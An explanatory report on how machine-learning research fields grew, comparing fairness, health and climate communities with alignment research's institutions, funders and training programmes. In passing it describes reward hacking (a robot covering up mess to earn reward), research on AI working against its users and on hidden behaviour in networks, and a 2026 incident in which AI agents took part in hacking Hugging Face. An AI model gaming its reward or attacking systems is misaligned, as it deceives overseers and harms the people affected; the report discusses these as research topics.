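A legal or commercial reason to adopt something helps it spread, whether or not it works. Epic's first sepsis model reached far more hospitals than TREWS because it came with software they already had. Measured by outside use alone, the Epic model would look like one of the biggest successes in medical AI, so judging success also requires an independent test of what happens to patients.

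These few well-documented cases can't show how often research gets used. Many projects with a willing user and a clear measure of success must have failed without anyone writing about them. Some kinds of influence also get more publicity than others. A forecasting centre announces its new model, but a bank has little reason to announce that it has dropped an unfair lending rule.

The fairness and health communities were particularly good at testing products that others had built. These tests depend heavily on access. Buolamwini and Gebru could use the companies' programs as ordinary customers, and the Michigan researchers had the records of a hospital that ran Epic's software. The researchers who studied New York's hiring tools had only what employers chose to publish, and they spent hundreds of hours looking for it.

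## Did community-building cause the growth?

Fairness, health and climate researchers all built institutions, and all three communities now produce more research than when they started. This is weak evidence that the institutions caused the growth, because nearly everything in machine learning grew in those years. The comparison also includes only communities that survived. Suppose 20 groups started equally well-run workshops in the 2010s, but only three had picked subjects that were about to become popular. Someone who studied just those three would find capable organisers in each and credit them with growth that was due to luck.

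Nobody can observe how these fields would have grown in the 2010s without the workshops. But the timing of events can rule out some other explanations, and a few communities that tried much the same things with less visible results provide a rough comparison. Economists have also measured the effects of meetings, funding and open data in other sciences.

### Rival explanations

By Silva and Oduro's counts, the boom in machine learning accounts for about two thirds of the extra AI ethics papers between 2020 and 2025. But many newcomers came to work on language models, and a subject that recruited none of them would have shrunk as a share of the field. Community-building may therefore deserve some credit even for the growth that only kept pace with the field. The boom also didn't increase submissions everywhere, since the health conference CHIL received the same number in 2023 as in 2020.

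Public shocks are a more specific explanation. For fairness, the obvious example is ProPublica's article on COMPAS in May 2016. The article can't have started the field, because the FAT/ML workshop was already about two years old and Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had published *Fairness Through Awareness* in 2012. Laufer and colleagues trace the field's origins to a broader concern about the use of machine learning in socially consequential areas, which has no single date. The article may well have helped turn the workshop into a conference, which followed 21 months later.

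The FAT/ML workshop gave researchers a place to discuss the dispute. At the November 2016 workshop, Chouldechova presented an early version of the proof that the two standards of fairness conflict. However, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had posted a closely related proof two months earlier, so somebody would have found the result without the workshop.

The timing of the climate community's start fits a surge in public concern very well. In October 2018, the UN's climate panel published its report on 1.5°C of warming, and school strikes spread over the following winter. The climate survey and the first workshop came eight months after the report. Public concern is a good explanation for this strong start, but a weaker one for why the workshop has met every year since, through a pandemic and the excitement about chatbots, either of which could have drawn its volunteers elsewhere.

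After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, AI safety's share of accepted papers rose sharply, while the share for AI ethics, a neighbouring subject, stayed roughly the same. A shock like this evidently doesn't help every community whose subject is in the news.

In health, new data are a serious alternative explanation for the growth. After a 2009 law subsidised electronic patient records, the share of US hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. MLHC's proceedings and the NeurIPS health workshops began in 2016. Neural networks had also become much better at reading images, which made radiology an attractive subject. Given these changes, some kind of health community would probably have formed regardless of who organised it.

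Company demand explains less of the growth. Large technology companies built up their ethics teams about four years after the first fairness workshop, and FAccT kept growing after Twitter and Microsoft cut theirs, though demand from other companies may have made up for the cuts. In climate, companies mattered a great deal for weather forecasting but created few jobs in most other areas.

### Communities that attracted less attention

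Efforts to interest computer scientists in the environment began before Climate Change AI. In 2008, the NSF gave $10 million to a group led by Carla Gomes at Cornell University to develop the field of computational sustainability, and it later gave another $10 million to a wider network. The group held an international conference in 2009, and the AI conference AAAI soon added a special track on the subject. The two grants together were about four times what Climate Change AI has awarded, so a lack of money can't explain why the older group became less well known among machine learning researchers.

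Computational sustainability also had practical results. Researchers at Cornell used birdwatchers' reports from the eBird project to model where migrating birds would be each week. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, used such predictions to decide when to pay Californian rice farmers to flood their fields and create temporary wetlands.

Climate Informatics began as a workshop in New York in 2011 and later became a conference. It brings climate scientists and machine learning researchers together, mostly to understand the climate, whereas Climate Change AI also covers cutting emissions from buildings, transport and industry. The narrower scope of Climate Informatics suits climate scientists but is less useful to researchers who want to work on electricity.

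Both of these communities started before the deep learning boom, which makes them imperfect comparisons. Computational sustainability also drew on optimisation and planning as much as on learning from data, and it fit better at AAAI than at NeurIPS. Two later efforts are more comparable. Machine Learning for the Developing World ran workshops at NeurIPS from 2017, and AI for Social Good ran them at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML in 2018 and 2019. One of the AI for Social Good workshops was at the same conference as the first climate workshop, in Long Beach in June 2019. Both efforts were active during the same boom as Climate Change AI and had much the same audience, but neither built as prominent an organisation.

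Climate Change AI had its survey and an organisation that kept working between workshops. It also had a better-defined subject than "social good", which can include malaria, homelessness and wildlife poaching. People who work on these have little reason to read one another's papers. Climate Change AI also benefited from foundations that already funded climate work, though their grants came two years after the first workshop. There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most.

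The other communities were not failures either, since newer institutions absorbed much of their work and some of their people. Gomes co-authored the 2019 climate survey. Claire Monteleoni, who co-founded Climate Informatics, became the founding editor of *Environmental Data Science*, the journal that collected papers from the climate workshop. AAAI's track on social impact now accepts the kind of research that AI for Social Good promoted. The growth of Climate Change AI may therefore overstate the growth of climate research, because some of its authors would previously have described the same work as computational sustainability.

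### What meetings do

In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. Nearly 3,000 political scientists had been about to travel there. The association had already published the programme, and *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin) used it to identify the people who would have met.

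They compared these people with participants in a similar political science meeting in the Midwest, which went ahead every year. A drop in collaboration among only the first group would suggest that the cancellation was the cause, because a general decline among political scientists would affect both groups. This is a difference-in-differences design. The data covered 17,467 academics who appeared in either meeting's programmes from 2009 to 2012.

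The cancellation reduced participants' likelihood of later writing a paper with another participant by 16%. The absolute effect was modest. In figures from an earlier draft, reported in Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017), the likelihood was 15.6% with a conference and 13.2% without one, a difference of about one participant in 42. The loss was in collaborations between people at different institutions, who have fewer other chances to meet. Joint papers by people who missed the meeting also appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average.

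Meetings may also help research get noticed. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Leite Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) used the same cancellation and found that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

The storm also cancelled the job market at the meeting, so presentations and conversations may not account for all of the effect. And a political scientist who missed finding a co-author in New Orleans may have written a different paper alone. The study measures who works with whom, so it can't show whether political science grew.

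An experiment at Harvard Medical School came closer to isolating the effect of conversation. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with administrators who were about to offer $50,000 grants for medical imaging projects. To apply, researchers had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organisers randomly divided the 402 participants among 12 rooms, where they spent 90 minutes looking at posters of one another's ideas. Everyone later received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details, so sharing a room mainly gave people the chance to talk.

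Sharing a room raised the probability that a pair would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%. This is a 75% increase, but there were only about 6,500 same-room pairs, so it amounts to roughly 18 pairs instead of 10. The result was barely statistically significant, at the 5% or 10% level depending on the model. Some participants may have chosen a partner from their own room instead of one they would have found elsewhere, which would make the net gain smaller.

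In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) then followed the participants' publications for six years. Pairs who met and had some interests in common wrote 1.2 more papers together, while pairs from the same field wrote about one fewer. The first figure is hard to reconcile with how rarely pairs applied for grants together, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. That direction suggests that an issue-driven workshop can be good at creating collaborations. A glaciologist and a computer vision researcher who both study melting ice have different skills and a common interest, whereas two computer vision researchers may see each other partly as competitors.

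Both of these studies concern a single event. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (Buehler, Daley and Demes, 2024) examines the effects of bringing the same people together for decades. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on cosmology and gravity in 1985 that paid mainly for meetings and travel. The researchers matched each of its 93 members with a co-author who had started publishing around the same time and had a similar number of papers and collaborators. The members wrote far more papers with one another than the matched group did, and other researchers cited the members' work more.

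This is weaker evidence than the storm or the experiment. CIFAR chose its members because they were promising, and matching on the number of papers doesn't remove differences in talent. The matched researchers were also never a group, so it isn't surprising that they seldom wrote papers together. The comparison does show that a convened group can stay closely connected for decades, much longer than most AI research grants last.

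To enlarge a field, meetings would also have to attract people who then change topic. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (2023) offers some support for this. Researchers whose co-authors already worked on a new topic were more likely to take it up, especially if those co-authors were prolific and had few other collaborators. This is consistent with topics spreading between co-authors, but co-authors also tend to have similar interests, and some would have switched anyway.

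Mentoring has at least one good test. Campos and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which CeMENT, a workshop for female assistant professors in economics, increased participants' publications and successful grant applications. The climate workshop's mentoring is similar but much less intensive, and is for people who may not yet have a research job.

### What money does

Funders often hope that a grant will persuade researchers to change direction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) tested this with data from the NIH, which invites proposals on particular topics and also runs open competitions. Myers measured how similar each invitation was to scientists' earlier work, then looked at who applied.

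Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A larger budget attracted only slightly more applicants. An earlier version of the paper, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a small change in practice, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

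The average climate grant was $144,000 for one year, about a seventh of that. The comparison is rough, because a biologist may need new equipment and staff to change topic, while a machine learning researcher may need only a new dataset. But the climate grants fit the general pattern, since the weather-forecasting team and Catalyst Cooperative were both extending work they had already begun. Probably few established researchers switched topic because of the money.

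In *The Economics of Science* (2024), a set of lecture slides, Myers reports that scientists who changed direction tended to stay with the new one, and that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. So paying people to switch is expensive but not necessarily wasteful. Students should be cheaper to recruit than professors because they have done less work on their current topic, although the NIH data do not test this.

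Longer grants may not make junior researchers more willing to take risks either. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of academics how they would use hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Respondents might act differently with real grants, but the result makes sense because a postdoctoral researcher with a three-year grant still has to find a job when it ends.

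### What open data do

A sudden change in access to satellite images is a better test of open data than citations to PhysioNet or MIMIC. From 1985, a private company ran NASA's Landsat programme, charged $4,400 per image and banned buyers from sharing the images. In 1995, the US government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let researchers share images for free.

In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles on each side, each the size of one satellite image. Cloud and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer clear images than others. Cheaper access should have helped research more on the blocks with many clear images, because there was more to buy and share.

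Articles about the well-covered blocks tripled relative to the others, and highly cited articles rose sixfold. Both started from a low base, as the average block had 0.15 articles a year. The researchers found no similar change in environmental science as a whole in 1995. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited most, and newcomers often studied neglected regions close to home.

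Some of these articles probably replaced others, since a geographer who writes about one forest has less time to write about another. Even so, this is the strongest evidence that any of the communities' main tools increases the amount of research. The closest parallel is MIMIC. But access is not always enough, as PhysioNet's slow first two decades show. Many scientists already wanted Landsat images and could not afford them, whereas few machine learning researchers wanted heartbeat recordings in 1999.

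### Two accounts of how fields form

These studies each isolate one mechanism, but a new field usually needs several at once. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, used ideas from research on social movements to explain why some groups that want to change their discipline gain prestige and stable institutions. They proposed four conditions, which Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) lists:

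- High-status researchers are unhappy with the main direction of their field.
- The movement has access to key resources, such as jobs and money.
- Its members have places to meet, recruit and organise, such as laboratories and conferences.
- They present their ideas in a way that appeals to people already in the field.

The last condition explains a good deal about the three communities. The climate survey showed machine learning specialists where they could contribute, and fairness researchers turned discrimination into quantities that an algorithm could optimise. This would help explain why mainstream venues welcomed the mathematics of fairness and largely ignored research on law and race.

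The theory fits less well on status. Fairness had Dwork from early on, but a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher led the climate survey, with its famous co-authors in support. High-status support was also not enough by itself. Yoshua Bengio co-authored the climate survey, but he also helped organise an AI for Social Good workshop at NeurIPS in 2018.

Frickel and Gross illustrated their argument with both failed and successful movements, but they did not test it statistically. Their conditions are also so broad that almost any successful field will seem to have met them. Health researchers, for example, had NIH money, senior supporters, good places to meet and an obviously appealing cause. The theory would be more useful if Frickel and Gross had specified how fully a community must meet each condition.

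Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel about the theory in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), and later studied the history of several young fields for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. But fields differed greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

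Bioethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most closely, had both. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that American doctors' organisations largely did not address. Philosophers and theologians took them up, and foundations paid for research centres. One of these, the Kennedy Institute, opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars within three years. When government commissions and courts needed experts, bioethicists were available. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

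The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, says that European doctors faced the same new technologies as American doctors, but their medical societies kept control of medical ethics. The Dutch medical association, for instance, negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the authorities without giving bioethicists a major role. If Baker is right, bioethics centres flourished in the United States partly because doctors there had not kept the same control.

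Fairness research initially resembled American bioethics, because ProPublica's article created a demand for experts and the workshop included some. But technology companies soon hired their own ethics staff and kept the final say over their products, much as European doctors had kept control of medical ethics. This comparison suggests that fairness researchers would be influential where nobody else had claimed authority. New York's hiring law gave them such an opportunity, because the regulator had no expertise, but few of them had studied enforcement.

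Muehlhauser also describes how advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology sought publicity before they had done much scientific work, and disparaged researchers in neighbouring fields. The resulting hostility plausibly slowed both fields. The climate and health communities instead sought out specialists from the start, so by the same reasoning they should have met less resistance from meteorologists and physicians. They seem to have, but no rival climate group antagonised meteorologists, so there is no comparison to show whether seeking out specialists made the difference.

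These histories are skewed toward successful fields, as is the evidence from the three machine learning communities, because successful fields leave more records. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk and partly because good sources existed. He warns that his summary of bioethics might be substantially wrong.

### Evidence for each mechanism

The communities' own records could provide much better tests. Climate Change AI could not afford to fund 37 teams with outstanding proposals in its first round, and those teams are a natural comparison group. Someone could check how many of them did the project anyway or still work on climate. NeurIPS could do the same for workshop proposals that it narrowly accepted or rejected. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

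For now, the evidence comes mostly from dates and from other sciences. In the table, "strong" means that a study with a credible comparison group found more research. "Moderate" means that such a study found part of the expected effect, or that good counts support it. "Weak" means that there is little evidence beyond timing and individual stories.

| Mechanism | Fairness | Health | Climate | Evidence that it increases research |
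|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops and conferences | From about 2014, before the COMPAS article | From 2016, after hospitals adopted electronic records | From June 2019, eight months after the UN report | Moderate: meetings create collaborations, but no study shows that they enlarge a field |
| Open data | COMPAS data in 2016, two years after the first workshop | PhysioNet in 1999, long before most of its growth | WeatherBench in 2020, before the best-known weather models | Strong for Landsat; weaker where few researchers want the data yet |
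| Grants | NSF and Amazon awards from 2020, after the conference began | NIH funding since 1999 | Awards from 2022, three years after the first workshop | Moderate for helping people already close to a topic; weak for attracting others at this price |
| Training and mentoring | Mostly through universities | Datathons from 2014, as well as doctoral programmes | Summer schools from 2022 | Weak for these communities; one good trial of mentoring in economics |
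| A written agenda | No single document | No single document | Survey in June 2019, the same month as the first workshop | Weak: one case |
| Public shocks | COMPAS article in 2016, before the conference | Pandemic in 2020, with no lasting rise in submissions at CHIL | UN report in October 2018, just before the survey | Weak: the dates fit for fairness and climate |
| Company demand | Ethics teams from about 2018, after the workshop | Varied employers, with no clear starting date | Important for weather models from 2022, small elsewhere | Weak: too late to explain how fairness began |
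| Growth of machine learning | Throughout | Throughout | Throughout | Moderate: about two thirds of the extra AI ethics papers; unknown for health and climate |

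## How has alignment research grown so far?

Academics who already attended machine learning conferences started most of the institutions in the fairness, health and climate communities. Alignment research began mostly outside universities, among people who worried about machines far more capable than any that existed. It now has much more private funding than those three communities had, but it still has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it.

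### From private institutes to conferences

The oldest organisation in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started in 2000 as a small American non-profit. The Future of Humanity Institute, part of Oxford University's philosophy faculty, opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to a leading figure at each institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI and Nick Bostrom at Oxford. Both warned that a superintelligent system could be catastrophic for humanity. Much of their work appeared in books and blog posts and gave machine learning researchers little to test.

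*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, turned some of these worries into problems that people could study on existing systems. It illustrated five of them with a cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up.
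- **Scalable oversight:** nobody can check everything the robot does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

This agenda resembled the climate survey of 2019, which also showed specialists where they could contribute. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) does the same for mathematicians. Each section covers a branch of mathematics and ends with an open problem that requires no experience in AI safety. One problem concerns programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Researchers have proved that two copies of a program will cooperate with each other even if the program cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will. Levine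 asks how long a proof the copies need to search for.

Many organisers have run alignment workshops. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, held one at NeurIPS in 2022. CAIS's *Field Building* also lists a competition to detect hidden behaviour in neural networks, an online course, $2,000 scholarships for students who find a research mentor, and free use of a computing cluster. The cluster plays a similar role to a shared dataset, because few students could otherwise afford to experiment on large models.

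Invitation-only meetings have been more important in alignment than in the other communities. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, brought AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence together in Puerto Rico. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has held alignment workshops by invitation since 2023, some of them just before NeurIPS or ICML. In 2025 it received commitments of more than $30 million for research and field-building, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). People from competing companies may speak more freely at a private meeting, but a newcomer can't get in by submitting a good paper, as a student can at the climate workshop.

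ILIAD, a newer conference that first met in Berkeley in 2024, is for mathematical and theoretical work on alignment. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, aims to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller welcome this aim, but point out that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

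Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, attributes the field's growth to early preparation. Before 2016, a few people worked out why the subject mattered. Over the next five years or so, their supporters gained skills and built organisations, so they were ready to recruit when AI became famous in 2022. This explanation is plausible and resembles the history of bioethics. But AI ethics also had a conference and experienced researchers by 2022, and its share of accepted papers barely rose, so preparation can't be the whole explanation.

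### How many people work on it?

The most detailed estimate, from 2025, is about 1,100 full-time workers, counting two people working half-time as one. Around 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects.

The estimate started with a list of 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and 49 non-technical ones. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications for each organisation, then made an intuitive guess. The results are rough. One organisation appeared twice in the technical list, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The estimate put Google DeepMind at 30 people, though a reader thought its safety team had more than 40.

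The growth rate is less reliable than the total. The estimate uses each organisation's current size for every year since it was founded, so it includes Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. This makes the early years look too large and growth too slow, at 21% a year for technical staff. An earlier count by the same person put the total at about 400 people in 2022. Growing from 400 to 1,100 in three years would mean 40% a year, but some of the increase comes from organisations the first count missed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026.

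The total also leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time, and they probably write most of the papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had a visible link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, according to a separate classification of accepted papers. At ICLR and ICML in 2026, only 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, too few to change the result much. The dedicated organisations are publishing more each year, but most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible link to them. The organisations may still have inspired some of these researchers, for example by defining problems they took up.

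### Who pays?

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Some of these commitments cover several years, so annual spending is lower.

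For other funders, the best overview is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors. Many of its figures are guesses. It gives $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, for instance, so the table uses the organisation's own figures instead:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
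| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of the philanthropic money in the digest in 2025, and its share should fall to between 55% and 60% in 2026. Its own funding is also becoming more varied. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million that year from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, across all its causes.

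Individual grants have become very large. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about 33 times the total that Climate Change AI awarded to its 34 projects. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

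Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The decision to give an initial $10 million to an institute meant to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. Applicants waste far less time than applicants for the climate grants did, but fewer people can spot a mistake.

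These totals depend heavily on what counts as alignment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. This is 7% of the $168 million above, which also includes security and field-building. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

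Government funding is smaller but still substantial. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, leads a grant programme with partners in several countries. *The Alignment Project*, published by the institute, puts the first round at over £27 million for more than 60 projects. The average grant, about £450,000, is roughly four times the average climate grant. The British research agency ARIA runs a separate £59 million programme on mathematical approaches to AI safety.

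Even this funding is not secure. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round would follow. The programme's website now says a similar round is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. About a fifth of the £27 million came from OpenAI, which raises the same question about company influence as Amazon's partnership with the NSF.

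### Training programmes

MATS, the best-documented training programme, pairs researchers with experienced mentors for about 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021. Over 80% of those who apply to stay on get another 6 to 12 months of funding. MATS is growing quickly. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces a move to three rounds a year. If each had 120 fellows, as the summer round did, MATS would train 360 people a year, more than half its total so far.

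The programme is expensive. Each fellow gets $1,250 a week to live on and $2,000 a week for computing, or $39,000 over 12 weeks. For 120 fellows, that is $4.7 million, almost as much as Climate Change AI has given out in grants in total. Housing, meals, offices and staff cost extra. But the programme offers far more support than the climate workshop's brief mentoring, because fellows can work full-time on a project with good equipment.

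MATS says that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. An earlier page, *Applying to MATS*, put the share at about 80% and added that around 10% had co-founded safety organisations or research teams. Even the lower figure is well above the 28% of newcomer-only computer science authors who were still publishing in their third year, though working in a field and publishing in it are different measures.

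It is much harder to say how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. About 2,200 people applied for the 120 places in summer 2026, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process. Language models screened the applications, scoring them for research skill, technical ability and soft skills. Mentors then ranked the roughly 600 people who reached the final stage. Anyone accepted through this process is likely to have other options in AI safety. Since MATS keeps its rankings and waiting lists, it could compare the last people it accepted with the first people it turned down. If 70% of the second group also found safety jobs, the programme's effect on employment would be small.

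MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the results are an upper limit. When respondents explained how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. A reference can help one person get a job ahead of another without increasing the number of researchers.

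BlueDot Impact runs courses for people who are new to the field. It started in 2022 and began making small grants in 2026. No employment figure comparable to MATS's was found for BlueDot. Other organisations run dozens of fellowships, and according to one review of the field, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete technical research fellowships in 2026.

Two thousand fellowship graduates is about twice the estimated size of the whole field in 2025. Some people do several fellowships, and some already have jobs in AI safety. Even so, if only half of the graduates wanted a permanent job, the field would have to nearly double in a year to employ them. Funding on the scale planned for 2026 could pay for rapid growth, but new organisations also need managers and experienced researchers.

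### The case for capacity-building

Coefficient Giving has a team that tries to increase the number of talented people working on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. It spent over $150 million in 2025 on programmes such as MATS, BlueDot and university groups. In 2026, a member of the team argued that this kind of work is still badly underrated.

A researcher who spends a short time persuading an equally talented friend to do research too, then returns to their own work, contributes almost two careers instead of one. This argument works only if people's careers are fairly easy to influence, and the main evidence that they are comes from surveys the team ran in 2020 and 2023.

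In 2023, 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, named the four most important influences on their careers without being given a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours with 20%, and conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, with 12%. Yudkowsky's writing got 11%, as much as almost any formal programme.

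Several people who described their careers in detail told similar stories. One, for example, met a researcher at a student retreat, applied to MATS, and took time off university to keep working with the same group. Such accounts make it plausible that meetings and personal encouragement matter, which fits evidence from other sciences that meetings create collaborations.

The survey can't show how large the effect is. Suppose 1,000 students join AI safety groups, 50 of them later work in the field, and a survey of those 50 finds that 30, or 60%, credit their group. The result would be the same whether the groups drew all 30 into the field or those students joined because they had already decided on the career. The survey also missed people who attended the same events and then did something else. The team surveyed people partly to evaluate its own grants, which may have made some respondents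 more generous.

One supporter of the argument, who had received a career grant and done a fellowship, admitted that they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, though the programmes made them useful much sooner. If that is typical, the programmes add perhaps a year or two of work per person, which is valuable but much less than a whole career. The team member who made the argument also acknowledged having no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with research, and that bad outreach could misrepresent important ideas or put off otherwise sympathetic people.

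Other critics agree that recruitment matters but think the programmes recruit too narrowly. The review that counted fellowship graduates found plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Organisations also struggled to hire operations managers, people to run training programmes, and grantmakers, of whom there were only 30 to 60 worldwide. Hundreds of people apply for some of these jobs, but few have both professional experience and a good understanding of AI safety.

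The way fellowships select applicants may contribute to the shortage. In the largest part of MATS's 2026 programme, research and technical skills made up 85% of an applicant's score and soft skills 15%. Research fellowships are a common way to gain contacts and credibility, so good managers who are mediocre researchers can miss out on both. MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders. Most of the evidence on hiring comes from a few organisations' own accounts, several of them from MATS and Coefficient Giving, so it may reflect those organisations' needs more than the whole field's.

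### How separate are safety and ethics?

As alignment researchers built their own institutions, they had surprisingly little to do with the fairness community. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from either field, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. They classified the remaining 6,442 papers and their authors as safety, ethics or mixed, based on which keywords appeared.

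They then looked at co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%. However, 51% of these authors had a mixed record. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent with there being only two groups, so the calculation seems to leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. Leaving them out would exaggerate the separation.

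Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields are fragile because they depend on so few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from co-authorship in general, where a few prolific people connect everyone else. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is better evidence that the fields are separate. It would help to have the same figures for other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, which may be just as separate.

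Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how seriously they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two fields' ideas. The model classified 95.4% as "disengagement". This is less worrying than it sounds, because a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to discuss the other field. Only 59 papers scored well on both measures, while 32 mainly attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to make such attacks.

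The two fields still share many problems, including how to explain a model's decisions, whose values a system should follow, and whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the work on benchmarks offers the best opportunity for collaboration. They also suggest studying how safeguards interfere with one another. For example, methods that make a language model less toxic can also make it more biased against marginalised groups, which a safety team that measured only toxicity would miss. None of the 59 papers that combined the fields addressed making models robust to attack, so there is a lot of room for such research.

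### How alignment differs from the three communities

Fairness researchers also worked for technology companies, but alignment research depends more on those companies. In the classification of papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Company researchers can study the strongest models and change how their employer trains them. They are also exposed to the pressures that ended the ethics teams at Twitter and Microsoft, and it can be hard to tell whether they work on alignment or capabilities. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them described jobs at Anthropic that involved pretraining, the stage in which a model gains most of its general knowledge, and one of the two also worked on alignment.

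Alignment research relies on a few philanthropic donors, who can move much faster than the NIH but can also change their minds. Health researchers relied on one government, but the NIH has a public budget and formal review panels. Some of the newer money for alignment is tied to the success of the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, owns a large stake in OpenAI. A fall in AI share prices could therefore reduce research funding and cut jobs in company safety teams at the same time.

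Alignment researchers are most worried about systems that do not exist yet, so they have to study weaker models and guess which results will carry over. By contrast, doctors can count deaths from sepsis, and the fairness community could test existing software on real faces. Alignment researchers now have some real incidents to study. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and investigators could read the agents' reasoning to find out how they had done it. Such incidents are still few, and a method that would have stopped this one might not stop a more capable system.

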